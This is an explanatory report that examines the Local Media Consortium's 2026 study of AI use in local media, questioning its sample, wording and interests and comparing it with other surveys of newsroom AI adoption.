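# The Local Media Consortium's 2026 Study of AI in Local Media

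## Who is behind the study, and how do local media earn their money?

On 12 November 2026 the Local Media Consortium (LMC), an alliance of local newspapers, broadcasters and news sites in North America, published a study of how local media use artificial intelligence. The study found that 97% use general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but only 16% have built AI into repeatable business processes.

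In the announcement carried by Editor and Publisher's *Local media widely adopts AI*, the LMC complains that local outlets don't yet use AI enough to win an audience and earn revenue, which they need to survive. How much weight that complaint deserves depends partly on who the LMC is and partly on how local outlets earn their money.

### The Local Media Consortium

The LMC is roughly a buying club. It pools the business of several thousand outlets, which gives them some leverage over companies like Google that a small-town newspaper wouldn't have alone. It negotiates with technology and advertising firms so that members pay less for services and earn more from the advertising they carry. Its partners include Google, Meta and AdCellerant, a digital advertising company, according to the Local Media Consortium's *Local Media Industry Looks to Optimize Cross-Platform Ad Growth in 2026* (2026).

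The Local Media Consortium has more than 150 member companies in the United States, Canada and Puerto Rico, which together account for more than 5,000 newspapers, radio and TV stations and online-only outlets. According to Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, members include The Boston Globe and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the newspaper chains McClatchy and Lee Enterprises, the public broadcaster Connecticut Public and the television company Circle City Broadcasting.

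The LMC says that its deals and programmes bring members more than $60 million in economic value a year. Spread evenly, that would be about $400,000 per company or $12,000 per outlet, though a large chain surely gets far more than a weekly. The LMC does not explain in its release how it calculated the figure, or how much of it is new income rather than savings. Because the LMC is estimating its own usefulness to its members, the figure should probably be read with some caution.

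Fran Wills, the LMC's chief executive, usually speaks for it in public. Under her, the LMC also runs NewsPassID, which lets advertisers buy space across many local outlets at once, and Digital On-Demand Services, which connects local media companies with vetted consultants and agencies. In September 2026 the LMC added an AI Accelerator. *Local Media Consortium launches AI accelerator to assess publisher readiness* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the LMC and a firm named Stellis AI examine an outlet's tech stack (all the software it runs on) and its readiness for AI, then give it individual recommendations. The Knight Foundation, a major funder of American journalism, pays for the programme.

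Wills told Abu-Fadel that publishers were already using AI but that "the coordination is scattered within organizations". Ten weeks later the LMC published a study that found much the same thing. She may well have been right, but the LMC already had a programme for this problem when it published the figures measuring it, which is useful context for reading them.

The LMC has a second AI study under way, which is easy to confuse with the November one. Editor and Publisher's *Local Media Consortium launches SMB AI study* reports that Digital On-Demand Services is working on it with the research firm Borrell Associates. It is about AI in small and medium-sized businesses (SMBs), the typical local media advertisers, rather than in the media themselves.

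### How a local outlet earns money

Advertising was the most common source of digital revenue among the outlets the LMC surveyed. McCormick (2026) reports in *Digital Gold Rush* that 92% used it in 2025, 69% used newsletters, 65% branded content (articles or videos that an advertiser pays for), 55% social media and 53% subscriptions. The categories overlap, since a newsletter may carry advertisements, sell subscriptions or do both.

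Much digital advertising is priced per thousand views. For example, a hypothetical site with a million page views a month, three ads on each page and a rate of $5 per thousand ad views earns $15,000 a month. If half the readers leave, revenue falls to $7,500, but its city hall reporter's salary stays the same. Newspapers set their print ad rates largely by circulation, and broadcasters set theirs by ratings, so they also earn less from advertising when they lose audience.

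Subscriptions and donations depend less directly on audience size. A reader usually arrives through a search or a shared link, returns a few times, perhaps signs up for a newsletter, and only then considers paying. Most people drop out at each step. Fewer visitors therefore means fewer paying readers, unless the outlet gets better at persuading the readers it has. One method is propensity modelling, which uses a reader's behaviour to estimate how likely they are to pay. In a piece for Nieman Lab, the LMC predicted that local outlets would use it to decide whether a given article should earn money through subscriptions, advertising or donations.

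Fewer than one in five Americans pay for news, according to Pew Research Center surveys cited in *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), from the Local News Initiative at Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism. In a separate survey of 1,101 people in the Chicago area, Medill found that many used local news but very few paid for it.

Marketing services are the exception to the rule about audience. The outlet acts as an advertising agency for, say, a local plumber. It builds his website, buys search and social media advertisements for him and keeps a margin. His advertisements may never appear on the outlet's own pages. The work depends on a sales team that knows the town's businesses, which many local papers have and Google does not. But in its February release, the LMC reported that 80% fewer respondents named agency services as a success than a year earlier, as growth in search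 and social media advertising levelled off.

Elections bring extra advertising money, but unevenly. Political advertisers spent a record $11 billion in the 2024 cycle, nearly 70% of it in a handful of battleground states. Nieman Lab reported that only 4.6% of the outlets in that year's LMC survey had a 50% rise in political advertising, and almost a fifth had no increase. Editor and Publisher's *Where the ad dollars are going in 2027* reports that the advisory firm BIA projects nearly $9 billion of growth in non-political advertising that year. Nobody knows how much of that local publishers will get.

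### What the LMC's members and their peers reported in February 2026

The LMC surveys the industry every year. It questioned executives and other professionals from member and non-member outlets between 22 September and 17 October 2025, and published the results in February 2026. Of the respondents, 47% said that their digital revenue had risen in 2025, 24% that it was flat and 19% that it had fallen. Digital revenue means all online income, from both readers and advertisers.

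The result looks like a continuation of what the two previous surveys found. The 2023 figures come from MediaPost's *Digital Ad Revenue Improves For Almost Half Of Local Media*, and the 2024 figures come from Nieman Lab.

| Year | Revenue up | Flat | Down | Expected a rise the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 49% | 21% | 19% | 79.7% |
| 2024 | 45% | 30% | 16% | 68% |
| 2025 | 47% | 24% | 19% | no separate figure |

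Each year, a little under half of the respondents report revenue growth, but far more than half expect it the following year. Nearly 80% expected revenue to rise in 2024, and 45% then reported that it had. For 2026, the LMC published only the combined share who expected revenue to rise or hold steady, which was 85%. Expectations have exceeded reported results two years in a row, but the respondents change from year to year, so this is not a strict test of their forecasts.

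The LMC presented the 2025 results as a turn from subscriptions to advertising. Its most striking figure was a 383% increase in respondents who named subscriptions as a top challenge, but it did not give the base for that increase. A rise from 6 respondents to 29 would qualify, as would a rise from 2% of respondents to just under 10%. If the LMC was comparing percentages, the earlier one was at most about 21%, since a 383% increase from anything higher would exceed 100%. Beyond that, readers can tell very little from the figure about how common the worry is. The LMC also left the number of respondents out of the release. The previous year it had 87 companies, two-thirds of them newspapers, and in a group of that size a few changed answers can produce a large percentage increase.

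The other answers fit the story of a turn to advertising rather badly:

- Income from subscriptions and donations rose at 30% of outlets and fell at only 6%. Digital advertising income rose at 37% and fell at 23%.
- 41% of respondents named digital subscriptions as a top success of the year.
- 27% said advertising was their fastest-growing stream and 15% said subscriptions. But nearly all outlets sell advertising and only about half sell subscriptions, so among outlets that have each stream the two did about equally well (29% and 28%).

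Wills's statement that subscription growth "has plateaued" may still be true, since a third of respondents reported flat income from readers, but the survey does not show that advertising is a safer source of income. Her statement also departs from her forecast in the Local Media Consortium's *Insight from annual LMC survey on successes, challenges, priorities and predictions* (2025), where she expected growth in 2025 and listed subscriptions among its drivers.

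The LMC reported that new advertising models (60%) and audience engagement (56%) had overtaken AI as the top trends to watch, with AI for operations third at 46%. Audience engagement was already ahead of AI for operations in the 2023 survey, at 59% to 49%, and both have since slipped by three points. This suggests that publishers' priorities changed little, though MediaPost's *Whipping Up Advertising* took the LMC's ranking as a sign that their attention had moved elsewhere. Publishers care most about finding readers and selling advertising, and they said so well before the LMC told them that AI belonged in those areas.

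### Closures, jobs and news deserts

These outlets are trying to adopt AI while their industry shrinks. The standard record of this decline is Medill's annual State of Local News Report, whose 2026 edition came out on 13 October. Its best-known measure is the number of news deserts, which are counties without any source of professional, locally based news. Medill's *Local news deserts skyrocket as newspaper closures escalate* (2026) reports that the United States now has 238, 26 more than a year earlier and the largest one-year increase in at least five years.

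About 1,500 more counties have only one local news source left, according to *米国のニュース砂漠、1年で26郡増加で238郡に 新聞170紙が閉鎖・統合* (久遠, 2026), a Japanese summary of the report. Together with the news deserts, they make up more than half of the country's 3,144 counties, and 47 million people live with little or no local news.

Newspapers account for most of the loss. Medill counted 170 closures between July 2025 and August 2026, which leaves about 5,400 papers, down 40% from nearly 9,000 in 2004. The 2025 report counted 136 closures (Poynter, 2025). The newer count covers up to fourteen months, so the weekly rate rose less sharply than the totals. It was roughly 2.8 closures a week, compared with 2.6 if the older count covered twelve months. Seventy-five new outlets, most of them digital, opened in the past year, too few to make up for the closures.

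The causes are falling revenue and rising costs. Analysts cited by the Local News Initiative expect newspaper revenue to fall by about 5% in 2026, mostly because print advertising is slumping and digital income is growing more slowly. Traffic to local newspapers' websites has dropped by 50%, according to Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report*, which reduces the income that was supposed to replace print revenue. Meanwhile, the price of newsprint rose by nearly 18% in a year, after American mills closed or stopped making it.

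Newspaper jobs have disappeared faster than newspapers. Newspaper employment fell by 7% in the year before the 2025 report, and more than three-quarters of the jobs that existed in 2005 are gone, according to PRSA's *As Newspapers Close, News Deserts Expand, Report Finds*. The decline continued into 2026, according to Medill's researchers in the Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). Rebuild Local News' *Local Journalist Index* (2026) counts 7.8 journalists per 100,000 residents nationwide, down from about 40 in 2002.

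The Southern Illinoisan, a regional paper in Marion, Illinois, illustrates such averages. It has three news reporters and two people covering sport for a territory the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. An editor there already knows that some work should take less time, but would have trouble finding a free week to redesign it.

Most of the papers that closed in recent years were small, and many belonged to independent owners who could not find a buyer. The LMC, by contrast, describes its member companies as operating "in top markets". Surveys of local media also miss the outlets that have already shut, so their findings about AI come only from outlets that are still open.

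### AI assistants, automated workflows and AI agents

The gap between 97% and 16% reflects two ways of using the same technology, and it is not unique to the news business. Jarboe (2026), in *88% Of Companies Use AI As A Tool*, makes a similar distinction for companies in general, between using AI as a tool and building a system with it. An ordinary task from a local paper's sales department shows the difference. Suppose a hardware store's advertising contract is about to run out.

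A sales representative using an **AI assistant** pastes last year's campaign results into a chatbot, asks for a renewal pitch, corrects the draft and sends it. The representative decides on every step, so a colleague may prompt the chatbot quite differently or forget the renewal altogether.

An **automated workflow** follows steps that somebody set in advance and that the AI cannot change. For example, thirty days before any contract ends, software pulls the results from the advertising system, sends them to a language model with the same instructions every time, and places the draft in the representative's queue. The AI only writes the draft, and nothing goes out until the representative approves it.

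An **AI agent** gets a goal and a set of tools instead of a fixed sequence of steps. The sales manager asks it to prepare renewals for every contract that expires this quarter, and the agent works out how to do it as it goes. It looks up the accounts, checks whether the hardware store has opened a second branch, drafts the pitch and revises it if something does not fit. Agents suit tasks whose steps vary from case to case, but their work is harder to check because two runs of the same task can follow different steps.

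A repeatable process, in the ordinary sense, is a task done the same way each time, whoever is on shift, with set inputs, steps and checks and a person responsible. It does not have to involve automation. A paper has a repeatable process using only an AI assistant if every representative follows the same page of instructions on which figures to give the chatbot, which prompt to use and who signs off the result. Even an advanced agent is not a repeatable process if one enthusiast runs it from his own laptop and nobody else could operate it if he left.

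## What did the study find, and how far can its figures be trusted?

In its headline, the LMC reports that 97% use AI assistants and 16% have AI in repeatable processes, and it concludes that "major revenue and audience opportunities remain untapped". The LMC adds in its summary, carried by Editor and Publisher, that local media adopted AI tools rapidly.

The word "rapidly" is safe enough to describe the spread of AI assistants, which went from almost nothing to near-universal use in the four years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The other claims need more care, because neither the headline nor the summary gives the number of respondents, the dates, the wording of the questions, or who did the fieldwork and paid for it. Readers can still learn a fair amount from the percentages and from how the LMC runs its other surveys.

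Between 81% and 84% of local media use an AI assistant but have no AI process. The share is 81% if everyone with an AI process also uses an assistant, and 84% if the 3% who use no assistant all have an automated process.

### What 97% and 16% measure

The first test is very easy to pass if the LMC asked about organisations, because one reporter asking ChatGPT for headline ideas would make the answer yes. In a company of 33 people who each have a one-in-ten chance of using an assistant, the chance that nobody does is 0.9^33, or about 3%. About 97% of such companies would therefore have at least one user, even though nine in ten employees don't use one. Colleagues copy each other, so real companies won't match this calculation exactly, but a figure of 97% could still reflect little use within each company.

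The LMC may instead have asked respondents about their own habits. In that case, the 97% figure describes the kind of people who answer LMC surveys, often executives, and is little guide to the habits of the reporters and sales representatives who work for them. The summary uses the phrase "local media organizations", which suggests the first reading. Either way, the figure may count someone who has tried a chatbot twice since the spring the same as someone who uses one all day.

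The second test requires much more. Before the hardware store's contract renewal becomes a repeatable process, a manager has to approve the change, somebody has to find time to design it, and the other sales representatives have to agree to work the same way. A company can therefore truthfully answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

Some of the gap between 97% and 16% exists because the first question is much easier to say yes to than the second. A gap like this would appear with almost any office technology, and it would exist even if local media were adopting AI at a sensible pace. For example, nearly everyone in an office can open a spreadsheet, but far fewer companies have a budget forecast that still works when the person who built it is on holiday.

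The 16% also depends heavily on what respondents took "embedded" to mean:

- One respondent might say yes because the outlet produces a single weekly newsletter with AI. Another might have three such processes and say no, because most departments have none.
- If the LMC offered a scale running from "experimenting" through "piloting" to "embedded", outlets halfway through a pilot would fall outside the 16%. A plain yes-or-no question would probably draw some of them in.
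- Much AI sits inside software that outlets already use. When a paper buys search advertisements for a plumber, Google's system typically sets the bids with machine learning. That is AI in a repeatable revenue process, but a sales manager who thinks of AI as ChatGPT may not count it.

Without the questionnaire, 16% is best read as the share of respondents who consider AI part of their routine operations.

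### How many respondents could there have been?

The two percentages limit the possible size of the sample. If everyone answered both questions and the LMC counted every answer equally, the smallest sample that gives 97% and 16% after rounding is 31 respondents, of whom 30 use assistants and 5 have AI processes. The next sizes that fit are 32, 37, 38 and 58. A sample of 87, the number of companies in the LMC's 2024 industry survey, also fits, with 84 using assistants and 14 having AI processes.

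The two percentages alone don't show how large the sample was. The 16% could represent five companies, or the sample could include thousands of respondents.

Researchers usually express the uncertainty due to sample size as a 95% interval. If they drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true share. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which works better than the textbook formula when the sample is small or the percentage is far from 50%.

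| Respondents | Number behind the 16% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 5 | 7% to 33% |
| 50 | 8 | 8% to 29% |
| 87 | 14 | 10% to 25% |
| 100 | 16 | 10% to 24% |
| 400 | 64 | 13% to 20% |

(Exactly 50 people could not produce the 97%, since 48 of them are 96% and 49 are 98%, but the interval is about the same for any number close to 50.)

With 100 respondents, the true share could be one in ten or nearly one in four. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many respondents.

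The gap between the 97% for AI assistants and the 16% for AI processes is much more reliable than the 16% itself. Even with 31 respondents, the interval for the 97% runs from about 84% to 99%, far above the 33% at the top of the interval for the 16%. Chance alone would not make a small difference look this large. Readers need the sample size if they are planning a budget around "only 16%", but not if they only want to know whether AI assistants are far more common than AI processes.

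These intervals are too wide for statements about LMC members. They are calculated as if the respondents were a small part of a large population, but the LMC has only about 155 member companies. If 100 of them took part, the margin of error for the whole membership would shrink by about 40%, since only about 55 companies' answers would be unknown. This adjustment doesn't apply to the LMC's headline, which is about local media in general.

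All these intervals also assume a random sample. Surveys that an industry body sends to its contacts rarely have one, because recipients choose whether to reply.

### Who answers, and for whom?

The annual survey run by the LMC gives some idea of whom the LMC can reach. According to Nieman Lab's *Local news orgs missed out on political ad money in 2024* (2025), 66% of the 87 companies in that year's survey were newspapers, 27% broadcasters, 4% mixed-format and 3% online-only. More than half were smaller community outlets, about a fifth were major metropolitan publications and 28% were companies operating in several markets.

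A group like that has about three online-only outlets. If the November study had a similar make-up, it could provide some evidence about newspapers, less about broadcasters and almost none about digital start-ups, which may well use AI differently because they have no printing press or transmitter to organise their work around.

Counting companies also makes it hard to tell how many outlets have AI processes. The LMC's members own about 32 outlets each on average, but a chain with sixty papers and a family that owns one weekly may each fill in one questionnaire. The share of outlets with AI processes could be far higher than 16% if the companies that have them are mostly chains, or far lower if they are mostly small independents.

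The Local Media Consortium sent its latest annual survey to what it calls "executives and professionals", who may not know how AI is used throughout their company. An advertising director may have no idea what the newsroom does with transcripts, and an executive at a chain's head office may never have visited some of its papers. This hardly matters for the 97%, since a respondent needs to know of only one user, but it could make the 16% much too high or too low. One chief executive may wrongly assume that staff follow an AI procedure he sent round, while another may not know that sales representatives have built a good one themselves.

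Self-selection could also have made the 16% figure too high or too low. Companies with AI processes may be more likely to reply because they are proud of the work. If 15 of 150 companies (10%) had such processes, and 10 of them replied alongside 53 of the other 135, the survey would report 16% (10 of 63) when the true figure was 10%. But companies that struggle with AI may be keener to reply because they hope for help. If 36 of the 150 (24%) had AI processes, and 10 of them replied alongside 53 of the other 114, the survey would again report 16%. A larger sample would not fix this problem if the same kinds of company kept replying.

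The second case is worth considering because the AI Accelerator opened shortly before the study came out. Its readiness assessment would naturally cover assistants and processes. The programme can also include research, since Editor and Publisher describes the LMC's separate study of small businesses as an initiative under the Accelerator. But the timing doesn't establish that the November figures come from the assessments, and advising individual outlets is different from producing an industry study.

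If the figures came from the assessments, they would describe companies that had asked for advice on AI. Such companies are probably interested in the technology but unsure how to organise it, which would fit a high first figure and a low second one. Where the figures came from also bears on who paid for the study, because the Knight Foundation's money for the Accelerator would have covered the study only if it was part of the Accelerator.

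### What does "untapped" mean?

The LMC's headline gives no number for its most important claim, that the use of AI to win audience and revenue is "untapped". The LMC found that few outlets use AI this way, and the word "untapped" adds its assumption that they would gain if more of them did.

A survey can support the first half if the LMC asks which tasks people use AI for and counts how many name subscriptions, newsletters or advertising sales. The 16% figure can't support it, because it covers business processes of every kind. A paper that uses AI only to sort its invoices could be counted in the 16%. A sales representative who drafts every pitch in ChatGPT is using AI for revenue, but she isn't counted if she has no repeatable process. The claim about audience and revenue therefore has to rest on other survey answers.

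A survey of this kind can show that few outlets use AI to sell subscriptions, but it can't show that this use is "untapped", which suggests that the other outlets haven't thought of it. Some may have tried it and gained nothing, or worked out that the software would cost more than it brought in. The survey records a "no" in all three cases.

Asking respondents whether they expect AI to raise revenue wouldn't settle it either, since expectations have exceeded results in the LMC's own surveys. Comparing the revenue of outlets with and without AI processes wouldn't help much. Only about 14 outlets in a sample of 87 would have such processes, and they would probably be larger and richer to begin with.

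An experiment would do better. As contracts neared expiry, the sales department would randomly give half the advertisers a pitch from the new AI process and the other half whatever the representative would have written anyway, then compare renewal rates after a few months. But if 70% of advertisers normally renew and the AI process raises that to 75%, the experiment needs about 1,250 contracts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small paper doesn't have 2,500 advertisers, so it could use the process for years without knowing whether it worked. The LMC exists to pool its members' resources, so it could combine results from a hundred papers and find out in a season.

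### The LMC's interest and its access

A low second figure suits the LMC, which offers publishers help with AI. Near-universal use of assistants suggests that outlets want AI, and a shortage of processes suggests that they need help with it. MarTech Series' *Local Media Consortium Launches AI Accelerator* (2026) reports that one purpose of the Accelerator is to "shape future training, resources and services". The Local Media Consortium's *LMC 2026 Digital Connections*, the programme for its May conference, lists a session on how publishers use Digital On-Demand Services, the LMC's consulting network, and the News Media Help Desk, which it developed with the Reynolds Journalism Institute. The examples include AI projects.

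The Local Media Consortium (LMC) has paired findings with its own services in this way before. Its February release listed the industry's difficulties and presented LMC programmes as the response. The LMC was expanding NewsPassID, its advertising network, to address advertisers' worries about appearing next to unsuitable content, and Digital On-Demand Services to address publishers' lack of technical resources.

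None of this suggests that the LMC invented or altered its figures, but an organisation with an interest can still influence how a study comes out, because it chooses the questions, decides how strictly to define "embedded" and picks the headline. Another organisation might have used the same 16% to report that one in six local media companies already runs AI as part of its routine business, which sounds like progress for a technology that is four years old. The LMC's interest is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the word "untapped" than to doubt the two percentages.

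Wills's advice also fits a sales campaign only partly. She told Abu-Fadel that training, which the LMC offers, was "a worthwhile investment". But she also advised outlets against buying expensive software until they know which bottleneck they want to remove, and against investing in AI only to cut staff. An organisation trying to sell as much AI as possible would be unlikely to lead with that advice. It is also unflattering for the LMC to report that the industry it represents has failed to move beyond chatbots.

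The best reason to take the study seriously is that few others could have done it. Heads of local media companies are busy and get many questionnaires, and they are more likely to answer one from the LMC, which negotiates their Google contracts, than one from a university they have never dealt with. The LMC can also reach sales, operations and finance staff, whom a survey of journalists would miss and for whom the question about business processes is mostly intended. It has separate committees for newspapers, broadcasters and community outlets, as well as an AI working group that was due to meet in Scottsdale. The group's members could quickly explain things that an outside researcher would need months to learn.

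This access will be even more useful if the LMC repeats the study. The 97% has almost no room to rise, so the 16% is the better figure to track. With about 87 different respondents each year, it would have to reach roughly 29% before anyone could be confident that the increase was more than chance. An increase to 22% could easily be chance. But if the LMC asked the same companies the same question both times, it could count how many had changed their answer. If companies changed their answers only at random, six changes would all go in the same direction about 3% of the time. So if even six companies had added AI processes and none had dropped them, that would be fairly good evidence of a real shift.

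## Do other studies find the same pattern?

Most other counts of AI use in the news business are well below the LMC's 97%. Those counts are older or use a stricter question, and the figure was 94% in a 2026 survey with a direct question about AI assistants. The evidence for a shortage of business processes is more mixed. Two catalogues of AI projects support the LMC's finding, but 85% of publishers in the 2026 survey said that they automate workflows with AI.

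### Do nearly all local media use AI?

The Associated Press surveyed nearly 200 local newsrooms in print, radio, television and online in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. According to the Local News Initiative's *Small, Local Newsrooms Slow to Adopt Artificial Intelligence, AP study shows*, small newsrooms had fallen behind larger ones, mainly because they lacked time and money. Some had lost the one employee who pushed for new technology. Others couldn't spare one of a handful of reporters for a month to learn a tool that might prove useless.

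At the time, AI was mostly specialised software that newsrooms had to fit into systems that often didn't work together. AI assistants such as ChatGPT avoid most of these obstacles because anyone can open them in a browser. Newsrooms still face them when they set up a repeatable process, especially one that has to connect to their other software.

AI use in local television still looked far from universal in late 2024. The Radio Television Digital News Association (RTDNA), a trade body for broadcast journalists, surveys American stations every year with Syracuse University. *AI and OTT use up, NextGen TV use drops* (Papper, Henderson and Mirabito, 2025) reports that 32.6% of TV news directors were "doing something" with AI in the fourth quarter of 2024, up from 26.6% a year earlier. That is about a third of the LMC's figure. The sample is excellent, with as many as 1,406 of the country's 1,918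 stations giving valid answers, depending on the question.

The question is the weak point, because a news director may take "doing something" to mean an official station project and forget the producer who pastes scripts into ChatGPT. Those who said yes also meant different things, which NewsLab says ranged from basic transcription to tools for translation and search optimisation. The figure is also two years old. More than 1,100 stations answered the next survey in late 2025, according to RTDNA's *Salaries fall in local TV newsrooms, spurning recent gains*. An AI figure from that round would make a fairer comparison.

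A British survey shows that question wording matters. For the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, researchers surveyed a broadly representative sample of 1,004 journalists between August and November 2024. They first asked how often each journalist worked with AI, then asked about each task on a list of 31. When shown the list, 56% reported using AI at least weekly, 27% less often and 16% never.

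About a third of the journalists reported using AI weekly when asked in general, compared with 56% when they saw the tasks. The lower figure comes from the institute's breakdown by gender, in which 36% of men and 30% of women use AI weekly. That breakdown must be based on the general question, since the two groups could not average 56%. RTDNA also asked a single broad question, so it probably missed a good deal of use too.

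Even with the longer list, at most 84% of the British journalists had ever used AI at work, well below 97%. The institute defined AI broadly enough to include rule-based automation, so the share who used AI assistants was probably even lower. But the institute counted people, so the two results are compatible if the LMC counted organisations.

The British survey also suggests that an outlet's reported AI use depends on who answers for it. Among journalists with the most managerial authority, 18% used AI daily, three times the share among those with limited editorial responsibility. A survey of executives about their own habits would therefore exaggerate how much their staff use AI. Asking executives about their company could understate it, since 49% of the journalists used AI for transcription or captioning at least monthly, but only 34% reported that anyone else at their main outlet did.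 The institute suggests that some journalists may also be uncomfortable telling colleagues that they use AI for story research.

For *Publishers apply AI to streamline tasks and improve audience experience*, the media and marketing trade publication Digiday surveyed 40 publishing professionals in the fourth quarter of 2025. Of these, 53% said their companies used AI for internal chatbots and AI assistants. The share was also 53% for voice-to-text tools and 53% for producing images, video or audio. Fewer said their companies used AI to recommend content (37%) or generate copy (33%). With 40 respondents, the 95% confidence interval around the 53% runs from about 37% to 67%. Some respondents may also have taken "internal chatbots" to mean tools set up by the company, and so not counted an editor's use of a private ChatGPT account.

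Digiday ran a later survey in 2026 with Piano, a company that sells subscription and analytics software to publishers. *The state of AI in media* reports that 94% of its 80 respondents said their organisation used general-purpose assistants. Use is very unlikely to have risen from 53% to 94% in a few months, so the wording and the choice of respondents probably explain much of the difference. The 94% is the closest match to the LMC's 97%, and a three-point gap is too small to be meaningful in a sample of 80. This makes 97% believable as the share of organisations where somebody uses an AI assistant, but none of these surveys is evidence that 97% of the people who work in local media use one.

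### AI text in published articles

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) estimated AI use from published articles, so their results don't depend on what survey respondents remember and are willing to admit. They ran 186,507 articles, published online by 1,528 American newspapers between 15 June and 15 September 2025, through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, for a total of 9.1%.

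AI use was more common at local newspapers than at national ones. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at newspapers with a print circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% at larger ones. If every newspaper counts equally, regardless of how many articles it publishes, the gap shrinks to 8.5% versus 5.0%. The researchers could match only half the newspapers to circulation data, most of it from 2019.

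Differences between owners were larger. Pangram flagged more than 15% of articles at Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, compared with less than 1% at Hearst and Nash Holdings. At Boone, it flagged 68% of science and technology articles and 56% of lifestyle articles, so the AI text was not confined to routine items like weather reports.

Pangram Labs says its program mistakenly flags 0.001% of human-written news articles. Outside researchers measured a rate of 0.08%. Russell and colleagues tested the program on 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when almost nobody had ChatGPT, and it flagged five, or 0.10%. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged human-written news articles at that rate, about 190 of the 17,059 flagged news articles would be false positives.

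That check used opinion pieces from three national newspapers, and the program might misclassify formulaic local stories rewritten from press releases more often. Some of the co-authors also work for Pangram Labs, which benefits if its product looks accurate, so it helps that Russell and colleagues compared Pangram with a competitor, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles. GPTZero gave the same verdict on 98.4% of the articles Pangram labeled human and 78.4% of those it labeled AI. At those rates, GPTZero would flag about 8.6% of the whole collection, so the total is more reliable than the verdict on any single article.

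The 9.1% is compatible with the LMC's 97%, because a detector can only find AI that leaves traces in the published text. A reporter who uses AI to transcribe interviews but writes the story herself leaves none, and neither does an advertising department that uses AI. Only 1,453 of the 34,608 writers in the collection, about 4%, had published any AI text. Almost every organisation in an industry can therefore use AI assistants while very few of its journalists publish what the assistants write.

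The articles also provide some evidence of repeatable processes. Pangram flagged 81% of the weather reports at Advance Publications, which tells readers that it uses AI for them. An outlet can standardise weather reports because it produces the same kind of report from the same kind of data every day.

Russell and colleagues found less sign of a system elsewhere. They examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. Only seven writers disclosed the use of AI, and 186 of the papers had no public policy on it, though some may have had internal rules. The researchers also checked the facts in 100 articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated and 100 that it labelled human-written. They found at least one false or invented claim, such as a made-up quotation, in 41 of the AI articles and 5 of the human ones. Careless papers may be more likely to use AI, so AI may not have caused the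 whole difference. Still, an effective review process should have caught many of these errors before publication.

### How much AI reaches the business side?

The best support for the LMC's complaint comes from the News + AI Field Report, which journalism scholar Djordje Padejski compiled for the Knight Center for the Future of News at Arizona State University. The center released it in October 2026. According to the summary in the Cronkite School's *A Field Report*, it covers 160 AI projects that 101 news organisations launched between late 2022 and the end of 2025. Most automate routine production, such as summarising, drafting, transcribing and translating. In interviews, Padejski heard widespread anxiety about what AI would do to traffic, audience habits and business models, yet he found relatively few projects for revenue, subscriptions or fundraising.

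Werdmuller (2026), in *A landmark study of AI in newsrooms*, puts the business share at 20% of the projects, so "relatively few" means about 32. More than half of the business projects, and every fundraising project, came from grantees of the American Journalism Project, a philanthropy that funds local news. The other organisations in the catalogue therefore account for at most 15 business projects in three years. Werdmuller concludes that newsrooms rarely experiment with their business models without outside help.

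Padejski's selection may exaggerate the shortage, because he drew on projects that newsrooms had made public. A newspaper has reason to announce a tool that monitors council meetings, but it gains nothing by telling competitors how it decides which readers get a discount. A catalogue of what newsrooms built will also tend to miss software that an advertising department bought. On the other hand, the organisations in it are mostly large national outlets, well-funded digital ones and some nonprofits. If even they built little for the business side, a typical local weekly probably built less.

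The J·Index, a much larger collection of examples of AI use in news organisations, suggests the same pattern. The journalist Katya Gorchinskaya runs the free database, which covers 142 countries, according to the Reuters Institute's *This journalist built a database tracking thousands of cases of AI adoption*. *What 3,326 documented AI cases reveal about how little AI has changed* (Langer, 2026) concludes from the database that almost everyone is "stuck on the lower rungs of the ladder".

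Langer's newsletter also identified 77 cases that make money, about 2% of the total, according to News Machines' *Which media companies are making money with AI in real life*. This share is far below Padejski's 20%, partly because a project can be meant for the business side without earning anything yet.

Only 23 of the 77 entries mention one of the big generative models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Some of the others describe systems older than ChatGPT, such as one the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter built in 2019 to predict which subscribers were about to cancel. Survey respondents may not count such systems as AI, so part of the business side may be less "untapped" than their answers suggest.

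### Why 85% in one survey and 16% in another?

Digiday and Piano asked their 80 respondents only about the business side of publishing. Besides the 85% whose organisations used AI tools to automate workflows, 84% were using or piloting AI in advertising sales or operations, and 79% to market subscriptions or memberships. If local media used AI at these rates, the LMC's headline would be wrong.

Chance can't explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the 85% figure runs from about 76% to 91%, far above any plausible interval for the LMC's 16%. The two surveys must have measured different things or sampled different publishers, and probably did both.

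Digiday's examples of workflow automation were custom agents and Zapier AI, a service that links programs so that an event in one triggers an action in another. Suppose a circulation manager connects her paper's newsletter sign-up form to a language model that writes each new reader a welcome email. The paper now automates a workflow with AI, but her publisher might well say no if asked whether AI is embedded in its repeatable business processes, either because only she can repair the connection or because he doesn't know it exists.

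Respondents described their progress much more modestly when Digiday asked how far they had got. On the business side, 76% said they were piloting or experimenting with AI, and only 18% were actively deploying it across several functions. At least 67% of respondents must therefore have had workflow automation without actively deploying AI across several functions.

Digiday's 18% is close to the LMC's 16%, but the two figures measure different things. A paper with one dependable AI process in its sales department should count towards the LMC's figure but not Digiday's, which requires several functions. With only 80 respondents, the interval around the 18% is also wide, from 11% to 27%. Even so, the same group of publishers produced both 85% and 18%, so the definition alone could account for most of the gap.

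The respondents probably differed too. Digiday's examples are Hearst, Thomson Reuters and the Belgian publisher DPG Media, and Piano's clients include the BBC and The Wall Street Journal. Publishers like these have engineers and data analysts, which a community paper with two sales representatives lacks. The community paper also handles fewer renewals or subscription offers, so automating them costs more for each one.

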